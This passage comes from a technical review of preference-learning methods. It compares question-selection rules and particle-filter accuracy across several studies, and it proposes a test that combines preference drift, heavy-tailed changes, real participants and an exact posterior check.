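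| How the system chose each question | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
| Highest information gain | 0.0152 |
| Gain times chance of an answer, all 120 lists | 0.0119 |
| The same, searching up to 80 lists | 0.0117 |

Choosing questions by plain information gain did worse than choosing them at random, probably because it favoured long lists that people often didn't answer. A question-selection rule needs an accurate model of how people respond. The full method beat random choice by about 10%, but Fukuda and Inoue don't report how much the errors varied between runs, so it isn't clear how reliable the ranking is.

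Like any particle filter that estimates a constant, theirs also tends to lose distinct values. Preferences don't drift in their model, and the program resamples after every answer without moving the particles. Even with uninformative answers, only about 40 of the 2,000 starting values would survive 100 rounds if everyone answered. The program therefore chooses its last questions using a small set of possible preference values, which may not include one close to the truth.

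Fukuda and Inoue found that all four errors were above a theoretical lower bound, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. The bound depends on the popularity of the least popular product, which can't exceed one in seven, so the bound can't exceed 0.0003 in this test. The smallest error was almost 40 times that. Comparing the filter with a long-run sampler, as Sørensen and colleagues did, would have been more informative.

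### The evidence side by side

None of these studies combines drift, heavy tails, real people and a check against an exact posterior. The table includes some studies from earlier sections that have two or three of the four.

| Study | Drift | Heavy tails | Real people | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley and colleagues | no | no | yes, but not in the filter check | full grid |
| Sørensen and colleagues | no | no | race results; preferences only for timing | no, long-run sampler |
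| Fukuda and Inoue | no | no | no | no |
| Merker and colleagues | no | no | 12 people with assigned goals | no |
| *PEARL* | added by the experimenters | no | recorded ratings | no |
| Zhou and Biyik | no, apart from a tiny allowance in the filter | no | mostly simulated answers | no |
| Duffield and colleagues | yes | no | match results | no, but a grid filter competed |
| Reuning and colleagues | yes | Student-t | judges' votes | no |
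| Kitagawa (2014) | yes | Cauchy | no | fine grid |

Reuning and colleagues come closest to this setting, but they use judges' votes rather than answers to questions that a system chose, and their Student-t distribution has lighter tails than a Cauchy. Kitagawa's test uses Cauchy drift and has a nearly exact reference for comparison, but its data are numerical readings rather than choices.

A small test with all four seems feasible. Experimenters could give each participant a goal, as Merker and colleagues did, and change it by a large amount at a time hidden from the system. With one feature and varied prices, they could use a grid to compute the exact posterior under Cauchy drift after every answer, and run each particle or Gaussian filter on the same answers. They would know when the goal changed, which they couldn't know in a study of people's own preferences. However, people may switch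 to a new instruction more cleanly than they change their minds.
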